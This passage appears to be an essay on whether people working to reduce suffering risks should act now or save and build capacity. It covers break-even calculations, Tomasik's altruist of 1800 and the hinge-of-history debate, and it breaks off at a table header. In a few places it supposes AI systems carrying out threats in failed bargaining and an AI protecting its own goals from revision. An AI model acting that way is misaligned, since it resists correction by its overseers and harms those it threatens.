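# Acting now or waiting: patient and urgent strategies for reducing suffering risks

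## The choice between acting now and waiting

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Suffering reducers are people and groups whose main aim is to prevent suffering, including in the far future. They are few and have little money, and they have to decide when to use it. They can spend now on work meant to lower s-risks, or save, learn and recruit for a later moment that may matter more and that they may understand better by then.

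Writers define "suffering risk", or "s-risk", differently. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses a 2016 definition by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, which refers to suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". *'S-risks'*, a profile by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, makes the comparison with Earth's past. Many people use the term more narrowly, for an outcome so bad that human extinction would be better, and this changes the odds considerably. 80,000 Hours finds it plausible that the future will hold vastly more suffering than the past simply because it may hold vastly more individuals, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself.

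Conflict between powerful AI systems is one much-discussed route to an s-risk. Two systems with different goals might bargain over resources and fail to reach a compromise. One of them may then inflict suffering as a tactic, even though neither wants suffering for its own sake. DiGiovanni argues that this could happen even though both systems would do better with a deal, because rational human opponents have gone to war despite having the same incentive to avoid it, and the known causes of their failures would apply to AI systems too. Researchers call this kind of s-risk agential because an agent causes the harm on purpose. Another example would be a sadistic or vengeful dictator with advanced technology.

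Digital minds could suffer on a mass scale without anyone wishing them harm. A civilisation spread across a galaxy would need enormous amounts of computation, and minds able to suffer might do some of it. DiGiovanni compares this to slavery, where much of the suffering came from owners' indifference to the people whose labour they used. Very detailed simulations of evolution, run for research, could also cause mass suffering if the simulated animals feel anything. How serious this "incidental" risk is depends on whether digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute, and on how hard it is to build minds that do the same work without suffering, which is not yet known. If such minds turn out to be easy to build, the risk is small by default.

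Wild animals are a third example. Settlers could seed other planets with life, and each seeded planet would on average repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history, including that caused by predation and disease. DiGiovanni suspects that the incentives to do this are fairly weak, but many people value untouched nature for its own sake and might want more of it. Animals may also already exist on other planets, with nobody to help them. DiGiovanni classifies this as a natural s-risk because no agent causes it.

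None of this has happened, and the nearest precedent is much smaller. The meat industry killed about 10 billion land animals a year around 1970 and about 70 billion by 2020. DiGiovanni attributes this rise to factory farming and considers the resulting suffering a large share of all the suffering in history.

In a 2022 profile, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on s-risks. Two organisations do much of the work. The Center for Reducing Suffering studies ethical views that give priority to suffering, along with broad measures such as political reform. The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on AI, above all on preventing conflict between AI systems, and also makes grants. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it asked donors for $400,000 to complete its funding for 2026.

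### Urgent and patient strategies

An urgent strategy spends most resources now on direct work (work meant to change outcomes itself), such as designing AI systems that are less prone to destructive conflict. A patient strategy saves money, or builds knowledge and a movement, to act later. The terms come from longtermism, the view that influencing the far future for the better is a leading moral priority. *The emerging school of patient longtermism* (80,000 Hours, 2020) describes patient longtermists as people who expect the crucial moment to come later and see preparing for it as the main task now.

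Advocates of either strategy have to explain how anything done today could predictably affect suffering in the distant future, and DiGiovanni offers two compatible explanations. The first, which favours urgency, is that an event in the near future could produce lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or commitments have become very hard to change. The obvious candidate is an AI system that defeats its competitors and then protects its own goals from revision. Anyone who can foresee such an event needs to predict only the years before it, and has to act in those years. The second explanation, which favours patience, is that later generations will know more about the s-risks they face but have less time to prepare, and that people now can leave them better equipped.

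Waiting takes three forms, which behave quite differently.

The simplest way to wait is to invest money and give it away later. William MacAskill (2019) observes in *When should an effective altruist donate?* that donors often find this strange, although hardly anyone objects when an idealistic 18-year-old spends four years at university before doing any good. A donor who fears a change of heart can put the money into a donor-advised fund, an account that pays out only to registered charities. This prevents the donor from spending the money on themselves, but not from choosing worse charities.

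Capacity building means investing in things other than money, such as research on priorities, training, recruiting, and relationships. In the podcast episode *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on global priorities research*, Baumann called it the centre's most important task and described it as a healthy, stable community together with "wisdom building", meaning better knowledge of how to reduce suffering. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish capacity building from direct work. *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025) places most of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research for 2025 under the heading "capacity-building research". The organisation wanted expertise, a reputation in one field, and working relationships with AI laboratories and government safety institutes, all of which it could draw on later.

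A patient outlook therefore does not imply large financial savings. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2020), in *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, argued that most of what longtermists call spending is investment for their community, because it pays for research, careers and recruitment that should bring in more people and money. He guessed that by 2070 only a small part of the movement's resources would be money that had been in financial markets since 2020. He leaned slightly more towards recommending saving to people who expect critical junctures within decades than to people who do not. A commenter on the essay added that such returns count only while they stay with people who share the original aim. A poor family that buys an iron roof with a cash gift may earn a high return on it, but the gains then spread through the economy and the donor cannot redirect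 them.

The third form is to leave hard questions to successors. A group can decline to settle now whether a given kind of digital mind suffers, or which rules should govern other planets, and count on later people to judge better. Convergence Analysis, a research group that has catalogued the open questions about timing, distinguishes two kinds of learning. Exogenous learning reaches a group from the rest of the world whether or not the group funds it, while endogenous learning happens only if the group funds the research or tries things out. A group that waits still gains from exogenous learning, but the chance to learn endogenously can be a reason to start early. Successors must also care about the problem, and DiGiovanni notes that someone still has to work out which present steps would help or hinder them.

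### A break-even rule

A short calculation puts the considerations on one scale. Let the influence of a time be the expected good that one unit of resources does if someone spends it directly at that time. Write L_0 for influence today and L_T for influence T years from now. A unit spent today does L_0 of good. A unit invested at a yearly return r grows to (1+r)^T, provided that nothing goes wrong. Let h be the yearly chance of losing the money or its purpose, so that the fund survives with its aims intact with probability (1−h)^T. Waiting then does more expected good than acting when

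(1+r)^T × (1−h)^T × (L_T / L_0) > 1.

A fund that earns 5% a year after inflation grows 4.32-fold over 30 years if it survives. If the yearly chance of losing the fund, h, is 2%, it has about a 55% chance of surviving and grows 2.36-fold in expectation. Waiting then breaks even if each dollar has 42% of the influence it has today. If h is 6%, the chance of survival drops to about 16% and the expected fund shrinks to 0.675 of its starting size, so each dollar must have about 1.5 times today's influence. Both values of h are illustrative, but the difference between them determines whether waiting is better unless influence changes substantially. If influence stays constant, waiting breaks even when h equals r/(1+r), where r is the yearly return. At a 5% return, this is about 4.8%, however long the wait.

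The 5% is debatable. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a short essay on giving to the global poor, uses 5.2%, roughly the real return on global shares over the past 125 years. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, put the real return from 1900 to 2025 at 6.6% a year for American shares and 1.6% for American bonds. In a statement on UBS's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2025* (2025), Paul Marsh gave a lower figure for global shares this century, 3.5%. The table shows what each rate would require of later influence after 30 years.

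| Yearly real return | Later influence needed if h = 2% | Later influence needed if h = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (US bonds since 1900) | 1.1 times today's | 4.0 times today's |
| 3.5% (global shares this century) | 0.65 times | 2.3 times |
| 5% (the worked example) | 0.42 times | 1.5 times |
| 6.6% (US shares since 1900) | 0.27 times | 0.94 times |

MacAskill suspects that the financial part of such a calculation gets the most attention because it is the easiest to quantify, and that it may matter least. Thirty years at 5% multiplies a donation by 4.3, but the best use of money can do more good than an ordinary one by a far larger factor. In his example, a charity that distributes bednets saves a life for about $3,500, while the American government spends about $7 million to save one at the margin, a ratio of 2,000. A difference that large would far outweigh the return on shares, whether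 a donor discovered the better opportunity while waiting or lost it by waiting. In the second case L_T would be near zero, and no realistic return would make up for that.

The rule also fixes the date T in advance, which real donors need not do. In MacAskill's example of a strategy he calls "watch then pounce", the best opportunity today is worth 1 per unit of money. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new one worth 2 appears, and in any year without one the best available falls by 20%. A donor who holds out for the new opportunity has a 52% chance of seeing it within seven years. Waiting is therefore worth 1.04 in expectation, slightly more than giving at once, even with no investment return and with ordinary opportunities getting worse. So L_T has to include the value of being free to choose when to give. To benefit from that freedom, the donor must recognise the right moment and still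 have the money when it comes.

The formula also simplifies by treating every loss as total, holding r and h constant, and assuming that investment returns are unrelated to influence. That last assumption would fail if the fund did best in exactly those futures where money could do least. The formula applies only loosely to other forms of waiting. For capacity building, r becomes the growth of a group's skills and membership, for which there are no standard published figures, and h becomes the rate at which people leave or organisations close or change their aims. If a group leaves a question to successors, nothing may grow at all, and the case for waiting then depends on L_T and on whether the successors share the group's concern.

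Few people follow a pure strategy, so the disagreement is mostly about proportions. Convergence Analysis points out that "later" can mean months or millennia, and that a group can spend any fraction of its resources in any period. Diminishing returns favor a mixture, because each year's first grants go to the best projects and the last ones go to weaker projects. To do the most expected good, a group would shift money between dates until an extra dollar did equal good at each. According to 80,000 Hours, everyone who takes the patient view seriously still wants some direct work now. Benjamin Todd, who worked there, once suggested, in a remark Cotton-Barratt quotes, that the most patient might put 0.5% of the portfolio into present problems where others would put in 4%.

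### Where the ten cases bear on the rule

Most of the cases concern influence. Brian Tomasik's example of an altruist in 1800 shows how far L_T can rise through learning, and how much of that learning comes from waiting alone. MacAskill's argument against the "hinge of history" claim, that people now are among the most influential who will ever live, bears on L_0. Baumann's 2020 case for saving first combines the shortage of urgent projects to reduce s-risks, which lowers L_0, with the return r that savers can expect.

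The timing of influence matters most for two decisions. Space settlement may remain open to influence until after the AI transition, the period in which AI comes to do most of the work, research and decision-making that people do now. If so, L_T for work on it would stay high. Safe Pareto improvements are changes in how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were. They may have to be in place before AI systems make binding commitments, after which L_T for that work would collapse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's changes of direction since 2013 show how much a group's estimate of L can change as it learns. DiGiovanni's unawareness argument raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can estimate L_0 or L_T well enough to compare them.

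For an investment fund held through the AI transition, both the return r and the risk of loss h could be high, since the same upheaval could bring very high returns and expropriation, the loss of savings to seizure, special taxes, inflation or a collapse of property rights. Part of h comes from value drift, the movement of a person, group or fund away from its original aims. Benjamin Franklin's 200-year trusts and the people who leave a movement provide evidence on this part. Cook and Corlouer's model replaces the single date T with a schedule of spending and lets all the terms change from year to year.

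## Tomasik's altruist of 1800: learning by waiting and learning by doing

Under the break-even rule, waiting is better if resources will do enough additional good later. They would do so most likely because people will know more. Brian Tomasik made an early argument of this kind in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013, revised until 2015). He writes about reducing suffering and helped found the group that became the Center on Long-Term Risk.

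The essay opens with an imagined conversation about safer seat belts between Tomasik in 2013 and his younger self in 2005. The younger Tomasik counts the injuries that seat belts prevent and assumes that all other effects cancel out. The older one replies that people who survive crashes go on eating, and that a person eats over a thousand chickens in a lifetime and roughly ten times as many fish, which makes seat belts look bad. But safer cars encourage driving, and more driving means more parking lots, which replace fields where small animals would live briefly and die painfully, so perhaps seat belts are good after all. More driving also means more greenhouse gas, a changing climate and less stable politics, which could reduce the chances of compromise in the far future. On the other hand, with fewer early deaths, people may feel less threatened and think further ahead. The chain of effects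 has no natural end, so the verdict depends on where the speaker stops counting, and the effects that come up last may be the largest.

Tomasik gives a similar example with numbers. A boy called Andrew sees people with needles in their arms at a blood drive and gives blood donation a score of −1. Over the years he discovers five more considerations, worth +3, −5, −2, +10 and −1. The first is that donated blood saves lives, and the largest is that a bigger human population may reduce the number of suffering wild animals. His running total goes from −1 to 2, −3, −5, 5 and 4, so he changes his mind three times. The five discoveries average +1 with a standard error of 2.6, so he can infer very little about the next one. If the average and the spread stayed the same, he would need more than 130 discoveries for the average to be two standard errors above zero. Even that estimate is optimistic,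 because, as Magnus Vinding, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, objected, such discoveries depend on one another in complex ways, and a new one can overturn the values by which Andrew scored the others.

In response, Tomasik favours actions that look good in many scenarios, such as promoting cooperation, better institutions and philosophical reflection. He calls this "punting" the hard questions to future generations. Socrates, for example, could not have found out whether the Higgs boson exists, but he could have encouraged the habit of inquiry that eventually led to an answer.

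Tomasik's main illustration is an altruist in 1800 who wants to do as much good as possible but knows almost nothing of modern economics, game theory, biology, cognitive science or the theory of computation. If he tried to pick the specific problem that would matter most centuries later, he would almost certainly pick the wrong one, though he might have guessed correctly that peace, reflection and institutions that benefit all sides would matter. Tomasik doubts that people today could do much better at naming a specific problem more than a few decades ahead, although he grants that a good guess would give them a lot of leverage.

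This is a patient strategy, but the altruist of 1800 spends his money on capacity building, in a very broad sense, rather than saving it. Tomasik adds that concrete projects can also prepare successors. For example, research now on helping wild animals might make people more careful about spreading wildlife to other planets.

### What reformers of the time achieved

In 1800 the organised British campaign against the slave trade was thirteen years old, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) describes Britain's sixty-year effort to suppress the rest of the Atlantic trade as the most expensive international moral action in modern history. It estimates that about 5,000 British people died in the effort, that it cost Britain 1.8% of national income a year, and that direct British efforts ended about 80% of the trade.

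Waiting would probably not have produced the same result. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown rejects the idea that modern economies simply outgrow slavery. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century without British pressure, though he warns that historians are better at explaining the past than at saying what would have happened otherwise.

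The campaigners correctly recognised the evil but mispredicted much of what followed. Most expected slavery itself to decline once the supply of captives stopped, but it did not. Many in Britain also expected other countries to follow their lead. Instead, slave traders switched flags, and ships carried an average of 525,000 captives per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), naval patrols against the trade freed only about 150,000 people in all and had less effect than Brazil's 1850 ban, which closed the largest remaining market. Kaufmann and Pape's estimate of 80% is much higher because they also credit Britain with coercing Brazil and Cuba into enforcing their bans.

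Reformers learned most of this by trying things. According to Brown, they began with a ban on the slave trade, then proposed a register of slaves, and then demanded milder treatment. When Caribbean slaveholders refused to cooperate meaningfully, the reformers pressed for gradual emancipation and finally for immediate emancipation. They could not have learned how slaveholders would respond to reform without attempting it.

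So an altruist of 1800 did have a concrete cause, opposing the slave trade, that could compete with promoting wisdom in general. But the trade was in plain view and near its peak, so nobody needed to forecast the twentieth century to oppose it. Tomasik's doubt is about problems much further ahead, and animal protection is a better test of that doubt. Chien-hui Li, writing for History & Policy, traces a strong evangelical influence on the animal cause when it became a reform movement in the early nineteenth century. Its supporters worried about beaten horses and cattle, and could hardly have planned for factory farming, which came more than a century later. A lasting public concern for animals was probably the most useful thing they could leave to the people who would face it.

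The slave trade is also an example chosen with hindsight. A fair test would include the causes that seemed just as urgent in 1800 and came to nothing.

### Successors with other values

Tomasik thinks the biggest danger in leaving the work to future people is that they may not share our values. He expects them to be intelligent, because selection favours intelligence, so he wants to promote "more wisdom" rather than just more intelligence. The danger is greater for negative utilitarians, who judge outcomes mainly by how much suffering they contain. Even after long reflection, most people might want to spread life through space, which would spread suffering too, so a wiser future could be worse by negative utilitarian standards.

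He gives two reasons to expect that wisdom would still help. More sophisticated people may feel some empathy for the minority's moral view, since they will recognise that it comes from brains much like their own. Even if they never share it, they should see that compromises that benefit both sides also serve their own goals. He compares this to democracy, which on average serves every group, including minorities, better than a randomly chosen dictator would. He admits that the conclusion is more tenuous for people with unusual values.

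British abolition offers some support for the second reason. Brown finds that many people in the eighteenth century already thought slavery was wrong and did nothing about it, so moral insight alone was not enough. Kaufmann and Pape argue that coalition politics was decisive at several points. In what they call a "saintly logroll", the balance of power forces a mainstream faction to bargain with moral activists. If this carries over to s-risks, a minority will win concessions provided it still exists as an organised group and has something that others need. That favours building a durable movement over counting on a general rise in wisdom.

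New knowledge can even work against a minority. Suppose 95 people want to spread life as widely as possible and 5 want to prevent the suffering this would bring. A discovery that doubles everyone's effectiveness also doubles the larger camp's lead, from what 90 people could do before the discovery to what 180 could. Compromise could still leave both camps better off, but only if the larger camp has a reason to offer it.

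Another objection is that deferring to successors would work only where it is least needed. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum post, collects arguments against protecting humanity from extinction first and leaving s-risks for later. In one, Lukas Gloor argues that careful, altruistic successors would already have averted most of the bad futures. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control. A commenter on the post doubts that things would go well even if humans did reflect, and compares human reflection to that of machines that are set on filling the universe with paperclips and first consider whether to make them green or blue. The commenter's reason is that many people approve of retribution or would accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous benefits.

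The same commenter says that keeping options open works best when the person who does so will also make the choice. This seems right, and saving to act later is easy to confuse with leaving the decision to others. A small group that saves money and keeps its aims can use what it learns before anyone loses control. If it leaves the whole question to humanity, it has to hope that humanity will both care and be able to act.

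### Who does the learning?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the best reason to give later is that donors will soon be able to identify much better opportunities. Researchers have rigorously assessed only a tiny fraction of what donors could fund. But he adds that if everyone stopped giving, most of the learning would stop too, because it comes mainly from current activity rather than the passage of time. A donor who does nothing for ten years can then find better options only because other people kept working.

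Christiano therefore advises donors to pay for endogenous learning now by funding the small share of projects that produce most of the useful knowledge. He considers most of these projects short of money. He would have donors postpone the much larger sums that go to delivering remedies people already understand, and wait for exogenous learning.

Estimates of the value of waiting can hide this dependence on others. *Investing to Give* (2020), by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, considers a fictional donor who can give $1 million now or invest it for ten years. Founders Pledge estimated a 70% chance that investing would do more good. On average, investing did nine times as much good, with a 90% range from 0.1 to almost 40 times. Waiting usually did better because of investment returns, but the high average comes mainly from exogenous learning, since many of the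 experts surveyed saw a meaningful chance that new knowledge would make giving more than ten times as effective. For gifts that help people alive today, where research is more mature, the average was 2.1 times. Founders Pledge warned that its experts disagreed and that its survey had important limitations.

Mary can learn without funding research herself because researchers, including those at Founders Pledge, will continue their work whatever she does with her money. Suffering reducers are rarely in her position, because so few people work on s-risks that there is hardly anyone else to wait for. A global health donor can stop giving for a decade with little effect on what they learn, but if the main funders of s-risk research did the same, much of the knowledge they hoped to use would never be produced.

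In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar division of labour by considering people's time. He describes people as "nearsighted" about distant threats. Someone might spend a decade on AI safety and then find that another risk mattered more, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that other researchers would have done the same work anyway. Better tools might also have made the work easier later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. In the break-even rule, that would make L_T more than ten times L_0, far more than a typical investment return could add in a decade or two. The tenfold figure is a judgement, and he gave no data for it.

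Other kinds of work lose value when postponed. Changing course early means less effort goes in the wrong direction. Training and better organisation pay off for longer if they come early. Growth compounds, and Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement at the start could well yield a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Some research also has "serial depth", meaning that one stage must finish before the next can begin, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure how much serial depth mattered.

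He therefore recommended working on direction, skills and growth first, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. Some of this research should still be done early, because it shows whether a risk is credible, attracts academics, and gives a movement a concrete issue to organize around.

For that schedule, Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, then about 25 years away. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he puts his median for AI that transforms the world at 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. The thresholds differ somewhat, but the expected date has hardly moved while twelve years have passed, so by his earlier reasoning, specialised work on AI should now take a larger share than it did in 2014. He still defends slow projects. A book may need five years to have an effect, but he sees only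 about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book keeps roughly 80% of its expected value.

### A worked example

How much a group gains by waiting depends on where its information will come from. Suppose a project is equally likely to avert 100 units of suffering or to cause 80. Acting now is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = +10.

Now suppose that a later signal will correctly indicate whether the project is good or bad 80% of the time. After a favourable signal, the project is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 80 = 64. After an unfavourable one, it is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 80 = −44, so the group drops it and gets zero. The two signals are equally likely, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 64 = 32.

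Waiting is better if the probability that the opportunity to act survives is above 10/32, or about 31%. This condition is lenient, since waiting would still roughly break even if the opportunity had an 11% risk of disappearing each year for ten years, or a 3.8% risk each year for thirty years.

The case for waiting weakens quickly as the signal becomes less accurate. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, waiting is worth 14, and the opportunity must have more than a 71% chance of surviving for waiting to be better. Below about 56% accuracy, the signal is worthless because the group would go ahead even after bad news.

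All of this assumes that the signal arrives whatever the group does. Robert Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992) showed that a firm should behave very differently when it can learn only by investing. In one of his examples, a firm can pay $3 now for something worth $3.20, or wait, after which the cost is equally likely to fall to $2 or rise to $4. Buying now gains $0.20, while waiting and buying only if the cost falls gains $0.60 on average. The cost changes whether or not the firm invests, so it should wait.

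His other example concerns a project worth $2.80 whose difficulty is unknown. The first phase costs $1, after which the project is equally likely to be complete or to need another $4. The expected cost of finishing is $3, which is more than the project is worth. Yet a firm that can abandon the project after the first phase gains −1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = $0.40 on average, so it should begin. The firm can find out how hard the project is only by working on it, so it learns nothing by waiting.

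The suffering project changes in the same way if its signal comes only from a small trial. If the trial is a tenth of the full project, it is worth +1 in itself, and the remaining nine-tenths are worth 0.9 × 32 = 28.8 if the group can still act when the result arrives. A group that waits without running the trial gets no signal and faces the original gamble later, if it can still act.

| Chance that the opportunity survives | Act now | Wait for a signal that arrives anyway | Wait when only a trial gives the signal | Run the trial now |
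|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 32 | 10 | 29.8 |
| 60% | 10 | 19.2 | 6 | 18.3 |
| 30% | 10 | 9.6 | 3 | 9.6 |

When only a trial can provide the signal, waiting is never better than acting at once. Running the trial is better than both if the opportunity has a more than 31% chance of surviving. A trial can be worth running even when the project looks harmful on average. If the bad outcome were 120 units instead of 80, carrying out the whole project would be worth −10, but running the trial with the freedom to stop would be worth up to 24.2.

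Delaying the trial also reduces its expected value. If the trial takes ten years and the opportunity has a 70% chance of surviving each decade, starting now is worth about 21, while starting in ten years is worth about 15.

Work on s-risks rarely allows such a clean trial. A trial may cause more than a tenth of the total harm, since nobody can withdraw a dangerous idea after publishing it. Nobody can observe how much suffering a project will prevent centuries from now, so a trial has to measure something nearer in time, such as how AI systems behave in simulated bargaining, and 80% accuracy in predicting the eventual outcome is an optimistic assumption. DiGiovanni's unawareness argument gives reason to doubt that such a measurement could show even whether the project would reduce or increase suffering overall.

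### Which questions will time answer?

Suffering reducers will learn some of the facts they need just by waiting. They will see which companies and governments control the most powerful AI, how many competing systems there are, and how cheap computation becomes. Industries and states with vast budgets are already working on these things, and a group with a few hundred thousand dollars would add almost nothing.

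Those answers may still come too late to use. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world will probably last until the change is under way, when only blunt, hurried responses remain. A group that waits for a clear date may in effect be choosing such a response. It can instead prepare for several possible dates, putting somewhat more weight on the early ones because people will be less ready for them.

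Whether digital minds can suffer is a question that falls somewhere between learning by waiting and learning by doing. Philosophers and neuroscientists study consciousness for their own reasons, so some progress will happen without funding from suffering reducers. They have less reason to work out which designs would let a mind do the same job without suffering, and suffering reducers may have to pay for that research themselves.

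Conflict between AI systems needs more deliberate work. Someone has to design tests that show which training methods make a system more willing to carry out threats, run them on real models, and persuade developers to act on the results. Companies have commercial reasons to make their systems cooperate in ordinary tasks, but weaker reasons to study rare and catastrophic bargaining failures. Ord's serial depth matters here because the steps have to happen in order, and a large sum saved until the last year would come too late to fund the earlier ones.

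Questions of value may stay open whatever anyone does. People disagree about how much happiness, if any, could make up for extreme suffering, and more evidence about the world may never settle that disagreement. Research could clarify the arguments, and a suffering reducer might change her mind after hearing them. Leaving the decision to others makes sense only if she trusts their judgement more than her own, including in futures where most of them want to spread life regardless of the suffering that comes with it.

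## MacAskill's argument that the present is not the hinge of history

Tomasik argued that an altruist in 1800 should have left specific problems to people who would know more. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) makes a similar but more general argument. If knowledge keeps growing, a given sum will do more good in the future than it can now, so altruists should mostly invest. The obvious reply is that the present is a uniquely important time.

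The moral philosopher Derek Parfit gave that belief its name. In 1984 he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". His reason was that people were quickly gaining the power to transform or destroy themselves. He thought that if they acted wisely for a few centuries, they would survive their most dangerous period and their descendants could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill points out that Parfit asserted this in print without arguing for it.

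Two views of history support the belief that the present is the hinge. The first is the "time of perils", the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase for a period when humanity has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to handle that power. The danger passes once humanity gains that wisdom or lives on several planets. The second is lock-in, which MacAskill associates with the AI theorists Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this view, a machine far more intelligent than people, or whoever controls it, could impose one set of values on the rest of history.

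### A precise version of the claim

MacAskill measures the importance of a time by its influence, which covers only direct spending, as in the break-even rule. Influence depends on the good a person could do, so someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become, and declined to talk him out of politics, was still highly influential. It also depends on what the person knows, so a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, had little influence in this sense.

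A later person can therefore be more influential just by having better judgement. Suppose a donor has a 60% chance of picking the right project and her successor will have an 80% chance. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, she should pass her money on as long as less than a quarter of it is lost in the process.

The hinge claim then becomes that people alive now are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live, where "among the very most" could mean the top million. This is bolder than anything Parfit wrote, since he spoke of the next few centuries. MacAskill made it bolder on purpose, because only a peak of influence now gives an altruist a reason to spend now. If the peak is a hundred or a thousand years away, the altruist has a reason to save for it.

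MacAskill (2019) had the impression that many longtermists he knew would put the chance that this century is the most influential in history above 30%. He reported this in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the forum post that became the chapter.

### The base-rate argument

The argument starts from the self-sampling assumption, under which a person should reason as if she were a random draw from everyone who ever lives, before looking at any evidence about her own position. If m people out of n have some property, her prior probability of being one of them is m/n. For example, the prior probability of being among the hundred funniest of Scotland's 5.4 million people is about 1 in 54,000.

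The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, which is ten million centuries. With a billion people per century, 10^16 people are still to come. If people also settle 0.1% of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars at the same density, the figure rises to 10^24. The prior probability of being among the top million is then

10^6 / 10^24 = 10^−18,

or about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. MacAskill also gives a far more modest case, with only a hundred trillion people to come, in which the prior is 1 in 100 million.

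Evidence can overcome a low prior. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million. A randomised trial that just reaches conventional statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and statisticians have called 100 "decisive". Fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 each would be enough, since 3^15 is about 14 million. But the case for the hinge claim consists of informal arguments about future events. Few outsiders have examined these arguments, and many of the arguments share assumptions, so nobody can multiply their factors this way.

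The claim is also "fishy" as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet a player who sees a jumbled order has no reason to doubt what she sees. If the cards come out in perfect sequence, she should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, someone who concludes that she lives at the hinge of history should suspect her reasoning. Suppose such reasoning would wrongly lead one person in a thousand to that conclusion. With a prior of 1 in 100 million, the claim would then have a probability of only about 1 in 100,000 after she had reached it. For the probability to reach 10%, her reasoning would have to mislead fewer than about one person in eleven million.

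MacAskill suspects that bias leads people to think the present is unusually important. People recognize the importance of events around them more easily than the importance of events they cannot picture, and those who want more action against extinction have a motive to believe the danger is real. He quotes Li Si, an adviser to the Chinese state of Qin, who told his ruler that the chance to unify the world was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example is awkward because Qin did unify China, which was about as consequential as an event in the ancient world could be.

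### How low should the prior be?

In the discussion under the 2019 post, Toby Ord replied that the argument depends mostly on its uniform prior, and that this prior is the wrong one. Some events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in, can happen only once and rule out later ones. If each century has the same chance of such an event, provided none has happened before it, early centuries are more likely to contain the event than late ones.

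When that chance is unknown, Laplace's standard formula gives a probability of 1/(n+2) that the event will happen in the next period, after n periods without it. Ord prefers a variant that uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to very high and very low chances and yields 1/(2n+2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the Jeffreys prior gives a probability of roughly 1 in 4,000 for this century. Ord thinks it is better to count lives than centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the probability to about 1 in 40.

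MacAskill rejects this prior for several reasons. Its result depends heavily on where the count begins. Counting centuries from the first mammals would give a far smaller probability than counting from the first farmers. The method would also have predicted that the most influential people were very probably in the past, and it treats "most influential" differently from other superlatives, such as "funniest". Finally, its probabilities need not add up to 1. For three people, one of whom must be the most influential, Laplace's formula gives 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to only 3/4.

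Much of the disagreement can be explained by a commenter's distinction between when something first happens and when it is most common. The first year in which anyone is called Steve probably comes early in the history of the name, while the year with the most Steves could come at almost any point. The hinge claim is about which time is most influential. But if the lock-in picture is right, that depends on when the first lock-in happens, because there is little left to influence afterwards. Ord's prior therefore suits the theory that MacAskill wants to rule out with his own prior. However, Ord's prior gives the chance that a decisive event happens, and people might be unable to affect that event.

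Ord's argument requires only some doubt about which prior is right. Someone who gives 10% weight to his prior of 1 in 40 and 90% to the uniform prior starts with a probability of about 0.25% that the present is the hinge of history. Raising that to 10% takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 44, rather than the 11 million needed under the uniform prior alone.

Mogensen's *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) objects to the claim to which MacAskill applies his prior. MacAskill stipulates an astronomical number of future people and so assumes that humanity survives, whereas Parfit thought the present decisive because survival was in doubt. Anyone who knew MacAskill's version of the claim to be true would have no reason to work against extinction this century, since it entails that extinction will not come for a very long time.

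Mogensen proposes to say instead that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. The low prior does not survive that change. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who live now or will live later. The chance of being in the top million is 1/N for each possible N, so the overall prior is the average of 1/N, which can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average of N. Take a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive when he wrote are the last, and a 90% chance of 10^24 people. Then

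E(1/N) ≈ 0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1.3 × 10^−5, while 1/E(N) ≈ 10^−18.

The correction is sound and raises the prior by thirteen orders of magnitude. But nearly all the added probability comes from the possibility that the present generation is the last, and someone could be among the most influential million of the last 7.7 billion people without having much influence. The present would matter enormously if people alive today could prevent that outcome, but we can't determine whether they can from the number of people who will ever live.

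| Way of setting the prior | Prior probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
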